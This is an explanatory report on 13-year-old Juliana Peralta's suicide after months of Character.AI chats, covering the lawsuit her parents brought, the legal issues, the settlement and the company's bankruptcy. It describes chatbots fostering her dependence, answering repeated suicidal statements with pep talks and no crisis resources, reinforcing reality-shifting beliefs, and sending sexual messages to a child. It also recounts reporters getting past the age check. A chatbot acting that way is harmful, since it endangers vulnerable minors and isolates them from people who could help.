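# The death of Juliana Peralta and the lawsuit Montoya v. Character Technologies

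## What happened to Juliana Peralta, and what do her chat records show?

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. For just under three months before her death, she confided in chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk with AI characters. She told one chatbot, called Hero, dozens of times that she felt suicidal. In September 2025, her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. The parties settled in 2026, before any court had decided whether the companies were responsible, so the evidence was never tested at trial. Public knowledge of the chats comes from two newsrooms that read a large part of them, excerpts that the parents' lawyers chose for their complaint, and Juliana's mother.

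### Character.AI and its characters

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. The company released the Character.AI website to the public in September 2022 and the phone app in May 2023, according to the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026), which the state's attorney general filed in a separate case against the company. Character.AI, which has about 20 million users, is the best-known companion chatbot service. These services offer chatbots built for conversation and emotional connection rather than practical tasks.

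The characters imitate celebrities, historical figures and people from cartoons, games and novels. Other users create almost all of them by supplying a name, a description and some sample dialogue. The company's language model, rather than a person, writes the replies. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Each time someone sends a message, it predicts what the character would say, based on the character's description and the conversation so far. Kentucky's lawyers describe the product as designed for entertainment, with factual accuracy a lesser concern.

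When Juliana downloaded the app in August 2023, Apple's App Store rated it 12+, as the company confirmed for The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). A 13-year-old did not need a parent's approval for an app with that rating. Juliana's parents say she used the app without their knowledge.

### August to November 2023

Juliana was in eighth grade, on the honor roll, and good at art and music. Montoya told the Post that teachers used to call home to praise her daughter, once for rescuing a friend from bullies. In CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*, Montoya said that in the last months of her life Juliana grew quieter and moodier and spent more time on her phone. Montoya attributed the moods to adolescence and assumed Juliana was texting friends. The family charged its devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya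 occasionally looked through the apps on Juliana's phone.

Juliana's parents told 60 Minutes, in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), that she had suffered from mild anxiety but had been doing well, and that she became increasingly distant in her last few months. Montoya attributes the sharp decline to Character.AI. But according to the Post's summary of the parents' complaint, Juliana already felt isolated when she began to confide in Hero. Both accounts could be right, since a lonely child may turn to a chatbot and the hours she spends there may make her lonelier. The dates alone can't show how much of Juliana's isolation led to her chatbot use and how much resulted from it.

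Montoya saw that her daughter was struggling with what looked to her like common adolescent problems, and made an appointment with a therapist. Juliana died about a week before the appointment. Montoya found her on the morning of 8 November 2023, less than three months after Juliana had created her account.

The police report, which the family received six months later, recorded that Character.AI was open on Juliana's phone when officers arrived. According to 60 Minutes and the parents' complaint, the open conversation was "romantic", but neither identifies the chatbot. Montoya did not recognize the app's name at the time and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney characters and anime.

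The family did not learn until 2025 what Juliana had been telling the chatbots. Montoya had found some of her daughter's social media posts and contacted the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm that represents families suing technology companies. A technical consultant then came to the house and helped her retrieve the conversations from the phone.

### The conversations with Hero

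Hero is modelled on a character in the video game Omori. Juliana went by "Kintoru" in the app, and the chatbots shortened this to "Kin". The Post's reporters viewed 300 pages of her conversations, and 60 Minutes read more than 300 pages of her chats with Hero. The two newsrooms describe the record similarly, which makes their accounts the strongest available evidence of what Juliana and Hero said to each other.

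The early chats are about difficult classes and trouble with friends. When Juliana wrote that her friends were leaving her out, the reply was "I'll never leave you out Kin!" When she complained that friends were slow to reply, Hero's response offered sympathy and then turned to the chatbot's own bond with her. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* quotes the line "But you always take time to be there for me" from that message, which ended with a reminder that Hero was there for her. A friend might write something similar, but friends are sometimes busy or asleep. The app always answers at once, so a child who compares the two will find the app more available.

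Juliana later began telling Hero that she was feeling suicidal, and 60 Minutes counted 55 occasions on which she did so. That averages more than four a week over the time she had the app, but the later weeks probably had more, since the first chats were about school and friends. In their complaint, her parents describe "almost daily" statements about self-harm, which is roughly consistent with the count.

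The Post found that Hero's tone did not change when Juliana's did. Around October 2023, Juliana wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write a suicide letter. Hero told her to stop, acknowledged that things were rough, and wrote, "We have to work through this together, you and I." Montoya calls such answers pep talks. The way the app works may partly explain why the tone stayed the same. A model that predicts what a cheerful, loyal character would say next will tend to keep producing cheerful, loyal messages, even when a user mentions suicide, unless its training or a separate safety feature changes the response. The app had no pop-up directing users to a crisis line until about October 2024.

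Hero suggested that Juliana tell people in her life how she felt, and transcripts seen by the Post show that it also advised her to go to the therapy appointment. Neither newsroom reports a message in which Hero encouraged her to die, and the replies they quote all discourage it. In their complaint, the parents stress that the chatbot also repeatedly encouraged her in these conversations, "both implicitly and explicitly", to keep coming back to the app. They say it never gave her any resources for getting help.

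### What a helpful answer would have looked like

Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist and the chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that research shows the right support at a critical moment can help a person who is considering suicide, and that a chatbot as well as a human can make survival more likely. Ideally, she said, a chatbot should steer the user towards crisis lines, mental health professionals or trusted adults. In some of the publicised cases, she said, chatbots seem to have failed to do this and to have put empathy and the "specialness" of the relationship ahead of keeping the person alive. Her remarks were general, and the Post does not present them as a review of Juliana's transcripts.

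Hero partly met that standard. It advised her to see the therapist and to tell people, which might have led her to a trusted adult. But it gave no crisis line, and the published messages show no sign that it treated her fiftieth statement of suicidal feeling as more serious than her first. Its line about working through it together, "you and I", comes close to what Moutier criticises, because it offers the relationship with the chatbot as the remedy.

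Hero's words were kind and sensible, but they fell far short because Hero could not act on what Juliana told it. When a 13-year-old tells a school counsellor that she wants to die, the counsellor can ring her parents, stay with her, or get her to a hospital, whereas Hero could only send another message. Any advice to seek help left Juliana to tell someone who could act, at a time when she was least able to, and if she did not, nobody knew. Montoya had arranged the therapy appointment based on what she could see, which was a moody and withdrawn teenager. The fullest record of how serious things had become was on Juliana's phone, and no one who could have brought the appointment forward had read it. Montoya told the Post, "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization."

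Encouragement may also reduce the pressure to tell anyone else. In a November 2025 assessment quoted by Kentucky's lawyers, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, said of chatbots in general that their empathetic tone "can feel helpful while actually delaying real intervention." The American Psychological Association had warned that June that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. Montoya has compared her daughter's messages to confiding in a wall. Unlike a wall, the app answered Juliana warmly each time, which could have made her feel heard and made it easier to keep the matter between herself and the app. The transcripts cannot establish whether it did.

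### The other chatbots

There is less evidence about Juliana's conversations with characters other than Hero. Montoya told 60 Minutes that her daughter had sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 chatbots, and that Juliana initiated none of them. The parents' complaint reproduces parts of her exchanges with two of these characters, Kaeya and Cyno. Kentucky's lawyers, citing specific pages of that complaint, describe the messages with both characters as sexual and the ones with Cyno as also violent.

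Montoya has read these records, and the family's lawyers have at least the parts quoted in the complaint. 60 Minutes reports reading only the Hero chats itself, and the Post describes and quotes only those chats. The excerpts are good evidence that chatbots sent sexual messages to a 13-year-old, but the claim that she never started such a conversation is based on her mother's reading of the logs, which no outsider has reported checking in full. Kentucky's complaint repeats the figure of 10 to 20 and the claim that the chatbots initiated the chats, but it takes both from the 60 Minutes broadcast and adds no independent confirmation.

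Montoya's account is still plausible. In 2025, two researchers from Parents Together, a family advocacy group, spent 50 hours on the app posing as children and teenagers, and logged more than 600 instances of what they classed as harm. One chatbot, an adult "art teacher", proposed a secret romance to a researcher playing a 10-year-old. The researchers were looking for harmful responses, and they used a later version of the app two years after Juliana's death, but their test shows that a character could steer a conversation with a supposed child toward romance.

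### The journals and "I will shift"

In 2025 Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, went through Juliana's handwritten notebooks with Montoya and noticed that Juliana had repeatedly written "I will shift." Marquez-Garrett had seen the same phrase in the journal of Sewell Setzer III. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had also died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, and his mother was already suing the company.

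The phrase belongs to the online subculture of "reality shifting", whose followers believe they can move their consciousness from their current reality into a desired one, often the world of a favourite film, book or game. Police interpreted the phrase this way in their report on Juliana's death. Tangermann reports in *Two Teens Allegedly Killed by AI Wrote the Same Eerie Phrase* that the topic came up repeatedly in Juliana's chats with Hero, and that Hero went along with it. In one reply, Hero wrote that "some versions of ourselves" might be living an awesome life in a completely different world.

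In the press release announcing the suit, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) wrote that Juliana, like Setzer, "appears to have believed that she could exist in the reality Character.AI created." The firm inferred this from a few words in a notebook. A more ordinary explanation is that both teenagers picked up the sentence from the same place. Shifters recommend repeating short affirmations, and Tangermann found a Reddit comment from 2019, three years before Character.AI existed, that gives "I will shift" as an example. The audiences for shifting and Character.AI also overlap. Users of the shifting forum on Reddit often discuss the app, and one Character.AI chatbot made to help people plan their shifts had recorded over 63,000 interactions.

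The parents' complaint makes a narrower claim than the press release. They say they do not know whether Juliana learned the term elsewhere, but allege that Hero "reinforced and encouraged the concepts". The published replies give that claim some support. The phrase itself shows that Juliana was interested in shifting, but not where she first met the idea, how literally she took it, or whether it had any part in her death.

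Outside the chats and notebooks, Juliana also left a despairing handwritten note dated October 2023 and posted about her mental health a handful of times on Discord and TikTok, where one post appeared to refer to suicide. These writings count against the claim by both Montoya and the law firm that Juliana spoke of wanting to die only to the chatbots. Marquez-Garrett said the social media posts did not stand out, and the published material from the posts and notebooks contains far fewer and far less explicit statements than the 55 Juliana made to Hero. Montoya discovered the posts only long after her daughter's death.

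## What did her parents allege, and how did the companies answer?

Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in federal court in Colorado on 15 September 2025. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists the case number as 1:25-cv-02907. Two law firms, the Social Media Victims Law Center and McKool Smith, represented the parents.

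The parents brought a wrongful death claim, a civil claim that a defendant's wrongful conduct caused a relative's death. *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots’ Harm To Minors* (2025), in the legal newsletter Mealey's, described the case as one of strict liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm done by a defective product even if nobody was careless, while negligence requires proof of carelessness. Press reports quote many of the parents' allegations but do not list the individual counts.

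The parents asked for damages and for a court order making the company change the app to protect minors. They also wanted limits on how it collects and uses children's data, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025). NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) reports that they wanted the company to withdraw the app until it had fixed the alleged defects, but The Star attributes that demand only to another Colorado family.

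The same lawyers also filed that family's suit and one other that week. The family's daughter, "T.S.", was 13 and needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents blocked the internet, used Google's Family Link controls and vetted every app she asked for, but in August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI, where chatbots had sent her obscene messages. The other suit concerned "Nina", a teenager from New York State. Her family said that the chatbots tried to turn her against her mother. When her mother read about Sewell Setzer's death and blocked the app, Nina attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care. She survived and, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, no longer uses Character.AI.

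### How the allegations work as legal claims

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the same defendants in October 2024, with help from the same firm. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the case could go ahead. Her order, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), is the best available guide to how the law applies to allegations like those of Juliana's parents.

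The parents first allege that the company made its chatbots imitate people, using emojis, typos and emotional language, so that children would come to depend on them. They say Juliana was "harmfully dependent" within a few weeks. In law this is a claim of design defect, meaning that the danger lies in how a product was designed rather than in a faulty copy of it. Garcia made the same claim in more detail, pointing to characters that stutter, show the three dots of someone typing, and insist when asked that they are real people.

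The sexual messages also support a design claim. According to the complaint, one chatbot continued after Juliana told it to "quit it". Lawyers can treat this as a product fault because the company could have checked users' ages or let them block indecent content. Garcia listed both omissions among the app's defects.

Juliana's parents also allege that the chatbots isolated her. They say that the company designed Hero's messages to persuade her that the chatbot was "better than human friends", and that she stopped feeling able to tell family, teachers or counsellors how she felt. This allegation connects the app's design to the wrongful death claim because it offers an explanation of how using the app could have made suicide more likely.

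Juliana repeatedly told Hero that she was suicidal, and her parents say the company did not refer her to help, tell them, contact the authorities or end the conversation. This is mainly a negligence claim, and it depends on whether the company had a legal duty to do any of these things. The lack of a crisis feature could also count as a design defect.

The age rating supports a claim of failure to warn, that is, that the maker did not tell users or parents about a danger it knew or should have known about. The parents say the defendants presented the app as safe for 12-year-olds. Misleading ratings can also support a claim of deceptive trade practices, which Fortune (2026) lists among the claims across the families' lawsuits.

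### Why the parents blamed the company for Hero's words

Another user probably created Hero, so the company might have tried to blame that person. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Garcia argued that it does not cover Character.AI, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

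Juliana's parents alleged that a chatbot's output "is created by" the company, because the company's technology largely determines how the characters behave. This fits how the app works, since the company's language model, not Hero's creator, generated the messages Juliana received. The argument would be weaker for a character whose creator had described it as violent or sexual, because the model would partly be following that description.

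### Why they sued Google

According to Garcia's allegations, as set out in Conway's order, Shazeer and De Freitas helped develop LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused on safety and fairness grounds. Its employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" such models produce. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies.

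In May 2023, three months before Juliana downloaded the app, Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing and the specialised chips that ran its model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the technology and rehired the founders and several key employees.

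Bergman wrote in the Colorado complaint that Google's infrastructure and funding made it "effectively a co-creator" of the app. The parents also alleged that Google had known for years from its own research that chatbots could dangerously mislead people.

The $2.7 billion deal came nine months after Juliana's death, so it cannot have contributed to it. The deal shows how close the companies became and who profited, but the case against Google rests on what Google did earlier. Conway found that Garcia's allegations about that period, if true, could make Google liable for supplying a component of a defective product and for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Under her ruling, Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. That limit would have mattered in Colorado too.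 Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and had been heavily involved in building it.

### What the companies said

Google spokesperson José Castañeda told The Washington Post that Google and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. Google does not own Character Technologies, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024). But Google had supplied the company with chips and hired its founders, which makes "unrelated" an odd description. The parents would have needed internal documents to test the claim that Google had no part in the design.

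Castañeda added that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in Google's app store. This mattered more to Nina's case than to Juliana's, because Nina's family accused Google of publishing fraudulent ratings, while the 12+ rating reported for Juliana's download came from Apple's store.

Character Technologies offered its sympathy to the family and said it invested "tremendous resources" in safety, including self-harm resources and features for minors. It also pointed to a separate version of the app for under-18s and a feature that gives parents information, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. These statements mostly described the app as it was in September 2025. The company added its crisis pop-up about 11 months after Juliana died, although Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown users helpline details for years. That makes it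 hard to accept the company's later statement to CBS News that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

### The ruling in Florida

The companies' legal defence is clearest in the Garcia case, where they asked Conway to dismiss the claims before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported.

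The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. Her examples of alleged design defects were the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, saw the decision as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI software as a product.

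On negligence, the defendants said that they had no special relationship with Setzer and therefore no duty to prevent his suicide. Conway agreed that Garcia could not rely on the usual exception, which covers hospitals and others who have custody of a person. But she found that the defendants did have a duty, because by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

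Their broadest defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers users' right to receive the chatbots' output, much as it covers video games and social media. The company also compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She was "not prepared to hold" that they were at that stage, which left the question open.

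*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory". FIRE argued that people use AI to create expression as they use any other tool, so the First Amendment must protect the result. It supported the company's request for an immediate appeal because the ruling might otherwise stand for years before a higher court reviewed it. FIRE has a point about the output itself, since a chatbot's messages can carry ideas and stories, and leaving them wholly unprotected would allow governments to censor them.

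Even so, much of the Colorado case could have survived a ruling that Hero's messages were speech, because a court can require age checks or a crisis pop-up without deciding what a character may say. The free-speech defence would have been a greater threat to the claims about Hero's affectionate tone, which consists of words. The parents' argument that the company creates the output made those claims harder to defend, because a company can more easily claim output it creates as its own speech.

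A Colorado judge could have followed or rejected Conway's reasoning, because one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another. Conway was also applying Florida's law on products and negligence, while Juliana's parents were suing over a death in Colorado. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases will end.

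Two Texas families had also sued, and the parties fought over whether that case would be public. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), one of the mothers said the company was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view" and had made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his care team's advice. Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, is a common way to keep a dispute private, and companies often require it in their terms of service. An arbitration clause would have been hard to enforce against Juliana's parents, because minors can generally back out of contracts and her parents did not know she had the app.

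### Could the parents have proved that the app caused her death?

Causation would probably have been the hardest part of the case. The parents would have had to persuade a jury that the defendants' wrongdoing more likely than not contributed to Juliana's death, even if it was not the only cause, and that her death was a foreseeable result. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal link to an earlier wrong unless the defendant could have foreseen the death or had a duty to prevent it.

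The parents could have tried to prove causation by showing that the chatbots made Juliana worse. The timing supports them, since they say her mental health and schoolwork began to suffer soon after she started using the app. So do the sexual messages, which could plausibly distress any 13-year-old. But the defence could have answered that she had mild anxiety and already felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero. It could also have read the jury Hero's advice to seek help, which weakens a claim that the app cut her off from help. Garcia could argue for a more direct link, because her son was exchanging messages with a chatbot moments before his death and she alleged that its replies encouraged him.

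The failure-to-warn claim had a different weakness. A warning can only prevent harm if someone sees it and acts on it, and Juliana's parents did not know she was using Character.AI. Their better argument was that the 12+ rating let her download the app without their approval. With a higher rating, her phone might have required their approval first, depending on how they had set up its controls.

The defence might also have blamed the parents. Anthony May, founder of the company Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise devices, and that closer supervision would have been appropriate once Juliana clearly needed help. A jury might have found this harsh, because Montoya had taken some precautions, and T.S.'s parents had taken far stricter ones but their daughter still used the app.

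The parents' strongest argument on causation was that the company could have got Juliana help and did not. Since Montoya had already booked a therapist, she would probably have acted at once if the company had alerted her to Juliana's messages to Hero. But the parents would first have had to establish that the company had a duty to alert them, and platforms that displayed helplines did not necessarily notify parents. A crisis pop-up would have been much easier to demand because pop-ups were already common on other platforms, but nobody can know whether Juliana would have called the helpline.

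The company could have replied that nobody there knew about her messages. The complaint says she told "Defendants" about her thoughts of self-harm, but no published evidence shows that an employee read what she wrote. Under Conway's reasoning this might not have mattered, because the duty came from releasing a product with foreseeable risks. The parents would still have needed to show that the app could have detected such messages in 2023. The pop-up that the company introduced in 2024 responds to phrases about suicide and self-harm, which suggests that it could have. Federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that a product was defective, but a judge may allow it if the company claims the improvement was not feasible at the time.

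## How did the lawsuit end?

The parents' case ended in a settlement, which the two sides announced less than four months after the suit began. The Social Media Victims Law Center filed the suit on 15 September 2025 and publicised it the next day. Companies often ask the judge to dismiss a complaint like this, as these defendants had done in Florida. Law360's list of its coverage of the Colorado case includes no such motion or ruling, so the judge probably never decided whether the parents' claims could proceed.

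### The January agreement

On 6 January 2026, the two sides in the Texas case asked the judge to pause it because they had reached a settlement. They expected the settlement to resolve similar cases too (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026). Similar requests followed in the other states, including Colorado (MLex, *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*, 2026). *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (Tiku, 2026) listed five cases in total: Garcia's in Florida, the Texas case, Nina's in New York, and the two in Colorado.

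At that point the parties had only settled in principle, meaning they had agreed to end the case but had not yet written and signed the formal documents. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings gave no details of the terms and contained no admission of liability. Defendants commonly settle without admitting fault, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence about what a jury would have decided.

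Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case on 7 January. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Colorado parties had asked only for a pause in their case, and they did not finish their paperwork until the summer.

Nearly a week after the news broke, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, quotes their promise that the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts". The statement also credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens". Four months earlier, the law center's founder, Matthew Bergman, had accused Character.AI of knowingly designing chatbots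 to "manipulate vulnerable children". Parties who settle often negotiate what they will say in public, so the change of tone doesn't show that Bergman had changed his mind.

### The signed agreements

At the end of July 2026, the parties told judges in Colorado that they had signed settlement agreements. They were still "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement", according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). "Minor" here refers to a child, not the size of the payment.

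Courts review children's settlements because a child generally cannot make a binding agreement to give up a legal claim. A parent usually agrees on the child's behalf, but the parent may also have a claim against the company and may be competing with the child for the same money. The judge therefore checks that the deal is fair to the child, that the lawyers' fees are reasonable, and that someone will keep the money safe until the child grows up. Approval also protects the company against the child reopening the matter at 18.

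The wait probably concerned T.S., the living child in the other Colorado suit, which Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists under a separate case number. Juliana's parents were adults settling their own claims and, as her successors, the claims she left behind. The parties were also reporting on both suits but mentioned only one settlement involving a minor. MLex's summary does not identify the child, and it is unclear whether a judge has since approved that settlement or formally closed the Montoya case.

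### What the settlement gave and withheld

Settlements like this normally pay the family money, but nobody has disclosed an amount. In *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026), Haley Hinkle, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, welcomed "some small measure of justice" for the families but warned against treating the settlement as an ending.

Neither side has explained why it settled. Tiku reported that the companies and the families' lawyers declined to comment when news of the settlement broke. The parents had good reasons to avoid a trial. Causation would have been hard to prove, and the defence could have questioned them in public about Juliana's mental health and their supervision of her phone. Even if they had won, an appeal could have added years to the case.

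By settling, the companies avoided the risk of a large verdict and of having to produce internal documents in court. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasted them with social media companies, which were then weeks away from a major trial over whether they had designed their products to be addictive. Google may have had another reason to settle, because its claim that it played no part in designing Character.AI's models would have been closely examined. These motives are inferences from what each side stood to lose.

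The public lost the chance to see the evidence tested at a trial. The full chat logs could have shown who started the sexual conversations, and experts for both sides could have argued over how much the app contributed to Juliana's death. Company employees might have had to say under oath what they knew in 2023 about children who told chatbots they were suicidal.

The settlement also left open whether AI companies are liable for what their models produce. The law professor Eric Goldman told Tiku that the settlements could prevent clear rulings on that question. Garcia's settlement ended any prospect of a higher court reviewing Conway's decision in her Florida case.

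It is unclear whether the settlement required any of the safety changes the parents had sought. The company had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

The agreement did not end Montoya's public role, whatever its terms on confidentiality. In September 2026, she appeared in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story about technology companies' attempts to write chatbot rules that exempt some of their own products.

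### Kentucky's separate case

The families could settle only their own claims. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer data protection law and other state laws, according to the law firm FKKS in *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The state alleges that the company put profits ahead of children's safety and lacked meaningful age checks and effective filters. When announcing the suit, the attorney general mentioned the deaths of two children, one in Colorado and one in Florida.

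Kentucky can show that the company broke consumer protection law without proving that the app caused Juliana's death. That makes its case easier in one respect, but a win for the state would not settle whether the app caused her death, which is the central question in her parents' suit. A trial could still bring the company's internal records into open court. It could also test some of the evidence about Juliana's chats, because Kentucky's complaint draws on her parents' complaint.

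### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware (case number 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character Technologies' chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed the company's bankruptcy filing on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a sworn declaration, he cited high legal costs, the company's struggle to make a profit, and potential investors' concern about litigation. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now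 to Your User Data?* (2026).

The lawsuits were only part of the company's financial problems. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal troubles. According to figures from that reporting, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it could not have covered its computing bill even if it had paid no lawyers or staff. It therefore depended on new investment, which the lawsuits made harder to find.

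A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to seek payment through the bankruptcy court. An unpaid settlement usually becomes an unsecured debt, meaning no particular asset backs it. Its holder is paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and may recover only part of the money. The halt does not normally protect other defendants, such as Google and the two founders. Governments can usually continue suits that enforce public safety or consumer protection laws, which would include much of Kentucky's suit, but they generally cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy.

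A bankruptcy court can sometimes make a creditor return a payment received in the 90 days before the filing. The Colorado parties reported their signed agreements about ten weeks before the company filed for bankruptcy, so the families might have to return any payment it made after that report.

There is no public evidence that any of this affected Juliana's parents. Nobody has disclosed whether they had received their money by October, or which defendant agreed to pay it. If Google or an insurer paid, the bankruptcy would have made little difference to the parents. The early court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the lawsuits would be handled in the bankruptcy.

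### The fight over users' chats

The company's most sensitive asset was its store of users' conversations. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They did not yet object to a sale but reserved the right to.

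Disney had offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology, without users' data or chats. In mid-November, the company chose a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, to make the opening bid for the app itself. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the firm offered $10 million and that the deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to move to the buyer without further consent.

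Forty-two attorneys general then moved to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Phil Weiser, the attorney general of Colorado, said families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder". The company had tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

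Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, which the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence and some other assets for $20 million. The two bids together roughly match the debt the company reported in October, but it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, so unsecured creditors may not be repaid in full.

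The company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the buyer would keep running the app and needed the data so that people could still access their accounts and chat histories. It also said it would not transfer the accounts of under-18s or any data associated with them.

That exclusion addresses much of the states' objection, but it works only if the company knows which users are children. A child who gave a false age could count as an adult. The company also did not explain what would happen to chats that adult users wrote before they turned 18. The sale still needed the court's approval, and the judge was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026.

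## What changed for children who use chatbots?

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and in May 2026 Colorado passed its first law on how chatbots may interact with children. Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, campaigned against that law because she thought it was too weak. The law's main requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will work.

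### Character.AI's own changes

The company added its crisis pop-up around October 2024, 11 months before Juliana's parents sued, so their suit cannot have prompted it. Megan Garcia's lawsuit, filed in October 2024, is a more likely influence, although the company may already have been working on the feature.

A crisis pop-up does not prevent sexual messages. It was already in place in 2025, when ParentsTogether researchers posing as children encountered a harmful exchange about once every five minutes. A supporter of the Colorado bill quoted that figure to lawmakers, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. An ordinary child might encounter such exchanges less often, but even at a tenth of that rate, a child who chatted for an hour a day would see about one a day.

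About six weeks after Juliana's parents sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It was also facing Garcia's case, the Texas case and two other new suits, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. The Colorado suit may well have added to the pressure, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

In December 2025, a 60 Minutes team tested the company's new safeguards and got past the age check by lying about their age. A link to crisis resources appeared during the conversation, but the team could dismiss it and keep chatting. The test was small and took place soon after the ban, and the company may have tightened its checks since. One argument for letting the conversation continue is that cutting off someone who is suicidal could leave them feeling more alone. The age check is harder to defend, because a ban on children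 does little if they can get around it this easily.

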